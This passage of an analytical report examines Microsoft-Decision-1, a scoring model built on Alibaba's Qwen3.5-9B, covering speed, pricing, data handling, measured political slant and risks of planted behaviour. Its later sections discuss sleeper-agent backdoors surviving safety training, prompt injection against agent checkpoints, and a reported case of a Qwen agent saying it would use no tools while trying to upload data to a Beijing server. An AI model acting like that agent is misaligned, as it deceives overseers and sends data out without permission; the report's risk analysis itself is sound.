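| H2O's time doubled, 150 ms added to both | 235 ms | 208 ms |
| H2O's time doubled, 150 ms added to H2O's only | 85 ms | 208 ms |

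Microsoft's model comes out ahead only in the last row. This doesn't prove that H2O's is faster in practice, because a model on a private machine doesn't share it with other customers, and a busy service might slow the same model down by more than a factor of two. Microsoft's claim to have the fastest model is weak without a fair comparison, which would run both models on the same hardware, under the same load and from the same distance.

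The claim may not cover Jev either. According to PyTorchKR, the editor's note on the revised announcement mentions adding Jev to the accuracy and calibration comparisons, but not to the speed comparison. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 92 milliseconds per task for Jev 1.14, 70 for Elephant 9B and 56 for Celeris-1.1 Decision. Its tasks and conditions differ from Microsoft's, so these times can't be used to rank the models against Microsoft's, but they are in the same range as Microsoft's 85 milliseconds.

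### What customers are likely to experience

JevBench recorded a median response time of 459 milliseconds for Microsoft's model over the network, based on 124 requests. That sample is large enough for a reasonable estimate of the median but not of the slowest response times, since the slowest 1% is only about one request.

The gap between 85 and 459 milliseconds probably comes more from the connection than from the model. In September, Benchmark Heaven sent its requests one at a time from a server in Germany. If it did so again in October and Microsoft's server was in the United States, each exchange crossed the Atlantic, and opening a new secure connection takes several exchanges. In the September test, Benchmark Heaven measured 650 milliseconds for Jev 1.13.0, about seven times what Artificial Analysis later measured for Jev 1.14, though TypeSafe may also have made the newer version faster.

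Kim and Qardahji of Microsoft later measured an even longer time, a median of 590 milliseconds, when they used the model to grade other systems' responses. They timed 60 checks, sent one at a time. Their inputs were probably long, which would add processing time.

The differences add up when an agent has to wait for each decision before making the next:

| Measurement | One decision | 20 dependent decisions |
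|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, within one cloud region | 85 ms | 1.7 s |
| JevBench, over the network | 459 ms | 9.2 s |
| Kim and Qardahji, grading responses | 590 ms | 11.8 s |

A customer can get closer to 1.7 seconds by running its software in the same cloud region as the model and keeping the connection open between requests. The delay hardly matters for decisions that don't depend on each other, such as sorting a day's feedback, because the program can send many requests at once.

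It also matters less when the decision leads to a slow action. In the Work IQ experiment, sending every question to Copilot took a median of 22.3 seconds. Using Jev to choose the tool first cut this to 5.6 seconds on 13 questions. Most of that gain came from avoiding slow searches, and a decision 0.4 seconds slower would have changed it very little.

### The price

Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a million decisions of 500 input tokens each cost $21. Smith notes that Jev has the same advertised price.

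The question and the option descriptions count towards the input. JevBench's decisions average about 950 tokens, so a million of them would cost $40. A list of 77 banking categories with 20-token descriptions adds 1,540 tokens to every request, or $65 per million requests, not counting the customer's message.

How a service charges for several questions about one document can matter more than its listed price. Artificial Analysis found that providers of most decision models charge for the document once, while others charge for it again with each question. In the test with 15 questions per document, Drex Max used about 9,000 input tokens and GLiDE about 63,000. At Microsoft's price, a million such documents would cost $378 at the lower count and $2,646 at the higher. Microsoft's customers can find out which way it charges by checking the token count in a reply.

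Even the higher price is small next to the cost of human review. Suppose a company makes a million routing decisions and, as in the earlier example, pays $2 each time a person checks one. If the model is unsure about 10% of them, reviews cost $200,000 and the model costs $21. Reducing that share to 9% would save $20,000. Such a company should choose the model that leaves the fewest doubtful or wrong cases, even if its tokens cost ten times as much.

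The price matters more where a language model would otherwise do the whole job without review. Kim and Qardahji estimated that 1,000 grading calls would cost $0.12 with Microsoft-Decision-1 and between $0.70 and $34.39 with 12 chat models. At the standard price, the $0.12 estimate works out to nearly 2,900 tokens per call. The estimates used list prices without providers' discounts for repeated input, so the difference may be smaller for customers who send the same instructions every time.

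### Trials inside Microsoft

Microsoft also tried the model on its own work, and Pogorelec reports four of these trials:

- The 10,000 comments that Xbox researchers sorted came from surveys, the game store Steam and the social network X. Microsoft called the quality competitive with that of GPT-6 Sol, at more than 14 times the speed and one two-hundredth of the cost.
- The Copilot team graded chat and agent responses, with results that Microsoft called competitive with GPT-5.6 Luna's, 100 times faster.
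- In incident response, where engineers deal with service failures, the model found relevant information better and faster than a language model that Microsoft did not name.
- In Microsoft Discovery, it evaluated experimental results three times faster than a language model, and the whole process of revising the next steps ran nearly four times faster.

These trials are closer to real use than multiple-choice benchmarks, but Microsoft reported too little to judge the results. It did not define "competitive" or give accuracy figures for the Xbox and Copilot trials, and it gave no numbers for incident response. It also didn't say how long it let the language models reason, which strongly affects their speed and cost.

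Xbox probably saved little money. If each comment took 500 tokens, including the list of themes, sorting 10,000 of them cost about 21 cents, compared with about $42 for GPT-6 Sol. That 200-to-one ratio matters to a company that sorts millions of comments a month, but a research team with one batch could reasonably pay the $42 if it got better themes or explanations.

Kim and Qardahji's later test gives a better idea of what "competitive" may mean for the Copilot trial. With a cutoff of 0.5, Microsoft-Decision-1 passed about as many good responses as GPT-5.6 Luna and three other chat models. But it would miss 31 out of 100 bad responses, while those four would miss 22 to 25. With the stricter default cutoff, it caught more bad responses than 10 of the 12 chat models but also failed more good ones.

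The speed advantage in that test was also much smaller than in the Copilot trial. The 12 chat models had median times of 2.1 to 9.0 seconds, or 3.6 to 15 times that of Microsoft-Decision-1. Microsoft's published speed ratios vary widely with the task and the model on the other side:

| Test | Compared with | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | GPT-6 Sol | 35 times |
| Xbox feedback | GPT-6 Sol | More than 14 times |
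| Copilot grading | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 times |
| Discovery evaluation | An unnamed language model | 3 times |
| Grading in Foundry | 12 chat models | 3.6 to 15 times |

Much of this variation may come from how much text the language models generated before answering. Companies should compare the decision model with a language model run at the settings they would use, not at its slowest settings.

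Faster evaluation alone cannot explain the Discovery result. Even if evaluation had taken up all the time in the process, making it three times faster would have made the whole process only three times faster, not nearly four. The more consistent scores may also have saved time by reducing how often the agents had to revise their plans.

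## What the product may inherit from its Chinese base

A model with good average accuracy can still inherit faults from its base model. People who distrust Chinese AI tend to raise three dangers together: that Alibaba gets customers' data, that the answers favour the Chinese government, and that somebody has planted harmful behaviour in the weights. Microsoft hosts the model itself, which removes most of the danger to customers' data. Researchers have measured political slant in several Qwen models, including other companies' decision models built on the same base. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone planted harmful behaviour in Qwen, though such behaviour would be hard to find.

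### Where the data goes

A file of weights can't send data anywhere by itself, and Microsoft runs the server that uses it. When a company sends a customer's complaint to Microsoft-Decision-1, Alibaba doesn't receive the text or learn that anyone used the model. Alibaba would receive every request if the company used Alibaba's own online service instead.

The customer still has to choose between European and global processing. With the European option, "Data Zone Standard", stored data also stays within the account's Azure geography. Nopanen chose the global option, "Global Standard", for test data because it is usually cheaper, but would treat customer data differently. The choice matters to a hospital in Stockholm, which has to follow European privacy law, but the hospital would face it even if Microsoft had trained the model from scratch instead of building on Qwen. Microsoft's general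 policy is not to train foundation models on customer data without explicit consent.

The terms are different for the plain copy of Qwen3.5-9B that Fireworks hosts, which Microsoft calls a "Non-Microsoft Product". Microsoft warns that customer data leaves its systems, that it shares data with Fireworks and that Foundry's documentation on where data stays does not apply. The two models have the same origin, so the terms differ only because of who runs the server.

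A customer could easily miss this. For example, a company that wanted to find out what Microsoft's training added might send the same real support tickets to both models. It would be safer to use invented tickets or to run a downloaded copy of Qwen on its own computers. Customers who use Microsoft's model through OpenRouter also send their data through that company, and should check its terms too.

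### Political slant in Qwen's written answers

Alibaba has a legal reason to control what its models write about China. Rules that took effect in August 2023 forbid generative AI services from producing content that incites the overthrow of the state or the socialist system, as the anoni.net community explains in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

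Refusals are the easiest effect to count. A study in the journal PNAS Nexus, summarised by the research institute CEIAS, tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, and the Western ones 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they wrote less and more often disputed the question, left out important facts or made facts up.

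In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B questions in Chinese from the same set. Another language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive topics, or 87%, to be censored. Interpretic did not name the judging model or say whether people had checked its work. It published the figure alongside its own uncensored version of Qwen. The anoni.net community had found no independent replication by 1 November.

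In the PNAS Nexus study, every model refused more often when asked in Chinese than in English, although this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The research project SpeechMap tested the older Qwen3 generation in May 2025 and found the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English and a less consistent pattern in Finnish. Customers who use Microsoft's product in English may therefore see a weaker effect than the 87% suggests.

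SpeechMap also got many error messages from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max service, which it took as a sign of a separate filter on the server. Any filter of that kind doesn't affect Microsoft's customers, because Alibaba doesn't handle their requests, but whatever training put into the weights still does.

A low refusal rate does not prove that a model is neutral. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions in several languages to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. Apart from DeepSeek's latest model, recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, but they often endorsed official positions. In a chart that seems to run from the most to the least pro-China model, Qwen3.8 Max ranks second of 25, behind DeepSeek R1. Chinese models also criticised the Chinese government in some answers, and GLM-5.3 Flash said plainly that China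 violates human rights.

Other tests point the same way, though they often combine Qwen with other models:

- The German company Aleph Alpha tested 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).
- NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models, including Qwen, on ten false claims from state-affiliated media. They repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time, as The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports. Ten claims are a small sample, and the figure is not for Qwen alone.
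- Research described in CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* found that Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

Some of this is probably deliberate. CEPA, an American policy institute, reports that when researchers got Qwen to reveal its reasoning, they found a directive to keep answers about China "positive and constructive". A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits the test results.

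Slant can also enter through ordinary training data. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on almost no Chinese state media. After 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, nearly 80% of its answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original model's. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic. Alibaba's undisclosed training data probably contains a lot of Chinese news, so Qwen could have a slant even on subjects that nobody at Alibaba chose to censor. American models are also trained on Chinese text and can pick up the same slant.

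The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of Qwen, but it has compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* names censorship as a possible risk to developers and consumers. CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models, as in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

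The State and Commerce Departments have also scored Chinese models against Beijing's talking points, using standard questions in Chinese and English, according to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*.

### What slant looks like in a scorer

A decision model can't refuse or repeat a slogan, so any slant takes the form of a number that is too high or too low. The results for written answers are only a rough guide to the size of that slant, because results changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no. Jev and other decision models also gave high probabilities to some pro-China positions.

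The most relevant measurements come from Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models to remove unwanted behaviour. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, used 496 pairs of requests. One request in each pair concerned China, and the other concerned a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. Each decision model rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how strongly a request called for restriction. The gap is the average extra restriction on the Chinese side:

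| Decision model | Base model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| d3-flash | Qwen3.5-9B | +20.4 |
| clef-flash | Qwen3.5-9B | +15.8 |
| elephant-1 | Qwen3.5-9B | +12.0 |
| StartLux-Decision-v1.1-9B-Instant | Qwen3.5-9B | +11.4 |
| AutoTrust-Decider-Mini-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | +11.4 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | Google's own | +5.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | OpenAI's own | −0.2 |

Hirundo did not list a result for Microsoft-Decision-1. But five developers started from the same Qwen model as Microsoft, and all five of their models had a gap of more than 11 points. Across all the Qwen sizes Hirundo tested, 16 of 17 decision models had a gap of at least 10 points. Unless Microsoft worked specifically on the problem, its model probably has a gap too.

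The size of that gap is much harder to guess. d3-flash's gap is nearly twice that of StartLux's model, although both have the same base. Among the smaller models, joey-1 and a StartLux model both start from Qwen3.5-2B, but joey-1's gap is 1.3 points and the StartLux model's is 11.0. The developer's own work therefore affects the gap, which weakens Leybovich's claim that the bias comes from Qwen and not from the vendors' data.

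Leybovich has better evidence that Qwen contributes much of it. Hirundo changed only the Qwen part of each model, and the gap shrank by 46% to 82% in every model where it had been substantial. Hirundo sells this kind of repair and designed the test, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Suppose a company blocks any request that scores above 50, and the average gap of 12 points applies to every request about China. The company would wrongly block only those that would otherwise score between 38 and 50. One that would score 45 rises to 57 and is blocked, but one that would score 10 rises to 22 and still gets through. The share wrongly blocked therefore needn't be 12%, and the harm is greatest where many requests are borderline, as they often are in political discussion.

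The effect could show up in work such as content moderation and hiring. IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026) summarises a report in the Australian publication The Strategist, in which decision models with a Chinese base were likely to remove jokes about President Xi Jinping from a discussion board. They also tended not to choose job candidates whose interests included support for Xinjiang independence. The summary mentions Microsoft as a maker of decision models but gives no result for its product.

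Slant would be even harder to notice in a search engine. Suppose a newspaper uses a decision model to rank its archive, and a reader searches for the Tiananmen Square protests. If an eyewitness account gets a relevance score of 0.4 when it deserves 0.7, it may drop to the third page of results. The reader will probably never know it exists, whereas a chatbot's refusal would be obvious.

The model could also pass a slant on to other models, even ones with an American base, if developers use it to grade other systems' answers and select training examples by those grades. If it gave low grades to accurate answers about Hong Kong, for example, those developers would tend to leave such answers out.

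Most business requests have nothing to do with Chinese politics, and a company that routes billing complaints would hardly notice a gap of this kind, though the problem could still appear in ordinary-looking data. Ozerov found that, in routine tasks, some models used official terms that implied Taiwan was part of China. A scorer that assigns customers to countries might favour "China" over "Taiwan" for an address in Taipei if both are options.

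Ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this slant. After Hirundo's repair, elephant-1's gap fell from 12.0 to 2.1 points, but its accuracy on a public benchmark of 110,520 requests only moved from 72.27 to 72.18. So Microsoft's first place on its own 36 benchmarks isn't evidence that its model is free of slant.

A customer can test the model directly, though, by comparing its scores for two matching requests. The output is a number, so there is no prose to interpret. Hirundo has published its pairs of requests, and running all of them through Microsoft-Decision-1 would cost about two cents at 500 tokens per request. A customer would learn more from pairs based on its own work, such as the same complaint about a Chinese official and a Vietnamese official.

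### How much retraining removes

Microsoft has already removed much of the censorship from a Chinese model. In 2025 it retrained DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, and released the result as MAI-DS-R1. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company used about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 examples about safety.

Microsoft then tested the model on 3,300 prompts about censored topics in 11 languages, and on 320 requests for harmful or otherwise prohibited content. It made the same comparison for R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version of the same DeepSeek model:

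| Measure | DeepSeek R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without censorship | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well answers addressed the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Score on the knowledge test MMLU | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |

Retraining removed nearly all the refusals without damaging the model's general knowledge. The relevance scores in the second row are a useful check, because a model can avoid refusing and still not answer the question. R1-1776 scored almost the same as Microsoft's model on censorship but clearly lower on relevance. R1-1776 also complied with slightly more harmful requests than the original model did. Microsoft's safety examples probably helped its model avoid that.

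Microsoft didn't measure whether the new answers were balanced. A model could answer a question about Tibet fully and relevantly while repeating the Chinese government's account. Ozerov found that recent Chinese models usually express their slant this way. Microsoft warns that the model may retain biases from DeepSeek R1. The test also covered topics that Microsoft had set out to correct, so the model may do worse on subjects Microsoft didn't think of.

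MAI-DS-R1 shows that Microsoft knows how to reduce the problem, but Microsoft may not have done the same work for its decision model. The public description of that model's training mentions no examples aimed at political bias.

Training a model to score ordinary requests, even with thousands of billing and spam examples, would do little to change how it scores a request about Xinjiang. All 17 models in Hirundo's test were versions of Qwen trained to make decisions, and 16 still had a large gap.

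Even targeted work can leave some bias behind. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models leaned less toward China, but that the original lean could still reappear. After Hirundo's repair, the five models that share Microsoft's base scored between 2.1 and 6.1 points, about the same as Google's decision model. That level may be good enough for many companies, but they need to measure it.

### Behaviour that somebody may have planted

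A developer, or an intruder with access to the training process, could teach a model to act normally except in particular circumstances. This planted behaviour could stay hidden until those circumstances arise, and a tester wouldn't know which ones to try. Political slant is easier to find, because anyone can ask the model about sensitive subjects.

Models from outside China can carry the same danger. Writing for Microsoft in *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how tampered datasets and tampered model files can both lead AI coding agents to run malicious code. Microsoft trained its decision model partly on public datasets, so it had to check those as well as Alibaba's weights.

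Further training doesn't reliably remove such behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted hidden behaviour in their own language models and then put them through standard safety training. The behaviour often survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment doesn't measure how often anyone plants such behaviour in practice. It also used chat models, and turning a text generator into a scorer may disturb the original behaviour more, though this would need testing before anyone relied on it.

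In February 2026 Microsoft presented a scanner that looks for signs of planted behaviour in open-weight models. It can find some types of planted behaviour and miss others, so a clean result makes tampering less likely but doesn't rule it out. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so only Microsoft can scan the finished decision model. The company doesn't appear to have reported whether it scanned that model or Alibaba's original.

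Two findings from October 2026 come closest to suggesting hidden behaviour in Qwen, but neither establishes that anyone planted it. In the first, the Canadian AI company Cohere ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an agent in a security test. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the attempt (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

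Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a second run of the same task went normally. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. One plausible innocent explanation is that a model trained on a lot of code written for Alibaba Cloud may sometimes reproduce its addresses. Cohere also sells competing models. Whatever the cause, the result is a good reason not to give an agent unrestricted network access.

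The other finding concerns Qwen3-Coder, a Qwen model that writes software. Hirundo asked it for the same web application many times and changed only the customer named in the instructions. At least one known attack worked on 70% of the applications for an American defence contractor and on 59% of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo tested one model and chose, from a set of 11 tasks, the one with the clearest differences. It could not determine whether the gap was intentional.

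Both findings concern other Qwen models, and abilities that Microsoft-Decision-1 lacks. Planted behaviour could directly do no worse than produce a wrong score at a chosen moment. This makes the product much safer than an agent built on the same base, although its customers' software acts on those scores.

Ordinary accuracy tests would be very unlikely to reveal such a fault. At its reported average accuracy, Microsoft's model got roughly 24,000 of the 147,137 benchmark questions wrong. If planted behaviour appeared once in 100,000 requests, it would account for one or two of those mistakes, and testers would have no reason to single them out.

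### When a score decides whether an agent may act

Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026), a post on the company's community site, proposes using the decision model to check AI agents' actions. Before an agent sends an email or moves money, the model estimates whether the action is within the agent's task, how much damage it could do and whether somebody has inserted instructions into the material the agent read. Ordinary code then compares the probabilities with fixed cutoffs and allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

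A small scoring error can have serious consequences. Suppose a company blocks any action with a probability of serious damage above 0.3. If the decision model gives deleting a customer database a score of 0.2 when it should be 0.4, the agent deletes the database. The error would be hard to notice, because the model's output contains no harmful text and 0.2 looks like a normal score.

The political gap that Hirundo measured makes models more restrictive about China, so it would usually lead a checkpoint to block a harmless action rather than allow a dangerous one. For example, the checkpoint might stop an agent that was collecting court records from Xinjiang for a human-rights group, and the group would lose time and possibly information. Plain inaccuracy, hidden instructions in the input and planted behaviour are more likely to let a dangerous action through.

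A company can limit the damage by having its code always require a person's approval for deletions and large payments, however safe the model rates them. For other important actions, it can also get a score from a second decision model built on a different base. This is especially sensible if the agent also runs on Qwen, since the agent and Microsoft-Decision-1 could then miss the same problems.

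### What Microsoft's safety tests cover

According to Bao, Microsoft tested its model with 5,250 requests from 11 safety benchmarks. These covered harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in a document or message). Microsoft reported that the model rejected harmful requests while remaining useful for legitimate ones. Bao gives no scores for the separate benchmarks, so the model may have done poorly on prompt injection even if it did well on harmful content.

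These tests are relevant to the agent checkpoint because an attacker who can't make a decision model write anything may still be able to raise or lower its score, for instance with a sentence in an email saying a payment has already been approved. The tests are worth running on every model, since a model's country of origin is a poor guide to the result. CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to such attacks than American ones, but NIST (2026) reported that the newer Chinese model GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

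The tests don't cover where customers' data goes, which depends on Microsoft's servers and contracts. They would reveal political slant only if the legitimate requests included subjects sensitive in China and Microsoft compared the results with those for similar requests about other countries. Bao mentions no such comparison. A model can also recognise harmful requests well and still have a large political gap. In Hirundo's tests, the repaired models still blocked harmful requests after most of their gap had disappeared, which suggests that the gap is largely separate from the ability to block such requests.

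A test of 5,250 requests is far too small to reliably detect planted behaviour. If a fault appeared at random once in 100,000 requests, the test would have only about a 5% chance of triggering it even once. If it appeared only in circumstances that the benchmarks never reproduced, the chance would be zero. To give customers better evidence, Microsoft would have to publish a scan of both sets of weights and the results of a matched-pair test on Chinese topics.

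## American products on Chinese weights: the commercial case and the response in Washington

Microsoft is one of many American companies that build on Chinese models. These models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public repository in the year to November 2026, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026). On OpenRouter, the three models that processed the most tokens in October were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

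Neither figure shows how much American business depends on these models. One download can serve a student's experiment or millions of customers, and OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices. But both figures are consistent with the count of decision models, in which 84 of 129 open projects build on Qwen.

That count, which Dong attributed only to unnamed statistics, is hard to trace. A 12 October news item on 新浪网 has many of the same facts about Microsoft's launch but not the count. Anyone could attempt a new count on Hugging Face, where many developers state their base model, but the result would depend on what qualifies as a decision model and whether multiple versions from one developer count separately.

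### Who builds on Chinese models, and who says so

Microsoft both resells Chinese models and makes its own versions of them. In March 2026, *Now in Foundry* (Osi, 2026) presented three mid-sized Qwen3.5 models to Foundry customers. The largest has 122 billion weights and uses 10 billion of them for each token. Customers who choose one of these models know they are getting Qwen. Microsoft-Decision-1 and the earlier retrained version of DeepSeek R1 carry Microsoft's name, and customers have to read the description to learn which model each is based on.

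Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has also said that American models power the vast majority of its AI applications, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026) reports. Both reports can be true, because a few applications can account for a large share of total use.

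The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. DoorDash told investigators that it had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so this use would not appear in trade statistics.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, was the least open of these companies. It sold Composer 2 as its own flagship model, and the public learned that the base came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI only after an independent developer identified it. Microsoft named Qwen3.5-9B as the base of Microsoft-Decision-1 on the day it launched the model. But people who buy products that use Microsoft-Decision-1 may still not learn this. For example, a company that sells claims software to an insurer may mention neither Microsoft nor Qwen.

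### Why Microsoft would start from Alibaba's model

Microsoft pays no licence fee for Qwen3.5, which matters a great deal at its price of $0.042 per million input tokens. A royalty of one cent per million would take almost a quarter of the revenue from those tokens.

Microsoft could have avoided both royalties and Qwen by training a small model from scratch, for roughly $3 million in computing costs. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, a model with nine billion weights would need about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same amount of data. That would take an Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its top speed about 1.4 million hours, at $2 to $2.50 an hour. The estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and any larger models that helped to produce the training data.

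Microsoft can easily afford $3 million, but to earn it back it would have to sell about 140 billion decisions of 500 tokens each, even if its servers cost nothing to run. A start-up with the same idea might not be able to build the product if it had to spend that much.

Saving time was probably a stronger reason for Microsoft to build on Qwen3.5. It launched its model 25 days after Almeida's post introduced Jev. Microsoft may have started work before then, but training and testing a new base model would have taken much longer than adapting one that already processed text well.

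Qwen3.5 models also come in a range of sizes, from 0.8 billion to 397 billion weights, so a developer can test a training method cheaply on a small one, repeat it on larger ones and choose the largest that still answers fast enough.

American companies offer fewer models of this kind. Reuters lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the independent ranking that congressional investigators consulted. The ranking is only a rough guide to the best base for a small scorer, which doesn't need to write code or solve long problems. Microsoft's quick move to Google's Gemma 4 suggests that Qwen was convenient for this job but not indispensable.

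Two House committee chairmen who object to Chinese models acknowledge that the models have competitive capabilities, cost less and allow more customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

*L'étrange paradoxe* (Guyot, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, treats the arrangement as a curiosity and presents the release as a case of Chinese AI letting Microsoft slash its prices. That is true compared with large language models, which cost far more per decision. But Jev, Microsoft's main rival, has the same advertised price, so Microsoft did not use the free base model to undercut it.

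### What Alibaba gains without a fee

Microsoft pays Alibaba nothing under the licence, and Alibaba doesn't see the requests from Microsoft's customers. Microsoft also keeps the improved model's weights private, so Alibaba can learn less from it than from a decision model that a developer builds on Qwen and publishes.

Alibaba benefits mainly because other people's work makes Qwen easier to use. Unsloth, for example, wrote a guide to training Qwen3.5 as a scorer, and Kev's makers published a scoring head for it. Developers who want a decision model can then find instructions, software and test results for Qwen, and have less reason to try anything else. Some of them may later rent computers from Alibaba's cloud business or pay for its larger models.

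Microsoft's choice is also good publicity for Qwen. Dong told investors that decision models built on Qwen could reshape how companies organise their work and how investors value AI businesses. One small model is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but Microsoft's endorsement matters to corporate buyers. Dong and 新浪网 both cite Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the company's tests of the model in areas from incident response to scientific discovery. Neither quotes anyone from Alibaba, and the remarks they report from Nadella are about the model's performance rather than its origin.

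American critics see a government strategy behind the free models. In a November report written with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The report also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that foreign users find it hard to leave.

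These documents are good evidence of what the Chinese government wants, but they don't show that Alibaba released Qwen3.5-9B for that reason. A cloud company has a commercial interest in giving away software that increases demand for computing power, and Meta released its Llama models without any instruction from Washington. Alibaba could also have had both motives.

Alibaba's position could become more valuable if the company changed its terms. The committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and they cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Microsoft would keep its right to use its copy of Qwen3.5-9B in either case, but it might not get the next version on the same terms.

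### The contrast with MAI-Thinking-1

Four months before it launched Microsoft-Decision-1, Microsoft was promoting another model, MAI-Thinking-1, by emphasizing where its training data came from. According to the technology site The Stack, Microsoft's pitch was that it had trained the model from scratch on "clean and appropriately licenced data", with no AI-generated text and no distillation from other models. Customers would therefore avoid the kind of legal trouble that led Anthropic to agree in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

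The pitch has limits of its own. The training data for MAI-Thinking-1 also includes publicly available web pages and public code from GitHub, and a writer whose website is in there may not consider it licensed. But it is still far more than Microsoft can offer for its decision model:

| Claim for MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft-Decision-1 |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch by Microsoft | Built on Alibaba's weights |
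| Licensed data | Alibaba's sources undisclosed |
| No AI-generated training text | Microsoft used synthetic data, and Alibaba probably did too |
| No distillation | Not known for Qwen3.5-9B, but Alibaba used it for the smaller Qwen3 models |

Microsoft had a practical reason not to build this product on its own flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, which would have made it slower and far more expensive to run. MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for each token, about four times as many as Qwen3.5-9B has in total. It also needs many graphics processors to hold its weights, whereas Qwen3.5-9B fits on one.

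The legal risk is also smaller for a scorer. Many copyright complaints concern chatbots that reproduce passages from books or articles, and a model that returns only probabilities can't do that. A complaint about copying books to train the model would still apply, though Alibaba did that copying.

The two products therefore don't contradict each other, but they make Microsoft's general message harder to rely on. Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* promises "no third-party dependencies" to customers who buy and manage models directly through Azure. In context this refers to billing, support and hosting, and Microsoft-Decision-1 doesn't depend on Alibaba for any of those. A publisher that chose MAI-Thinking-1 for its data could easily assume the phrase also covers a model's origin, which it would have to check separately for each Microsoft model.

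### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026, a month before Microsoft's launch, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese AI developers. The agencies assessed that six leading companies had run "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against the most advanced American models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists Alibaba among the six, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

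Distillation on this scale requires sending a very large number of questions to a model such as Claude or GPT. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems, and an ordinary account that sent millions of questions would attract attention. The House committees describe Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to send the questions.

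Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though using false accounts to do it is harder to defend. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). In the same article, an unnamed American official calls it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

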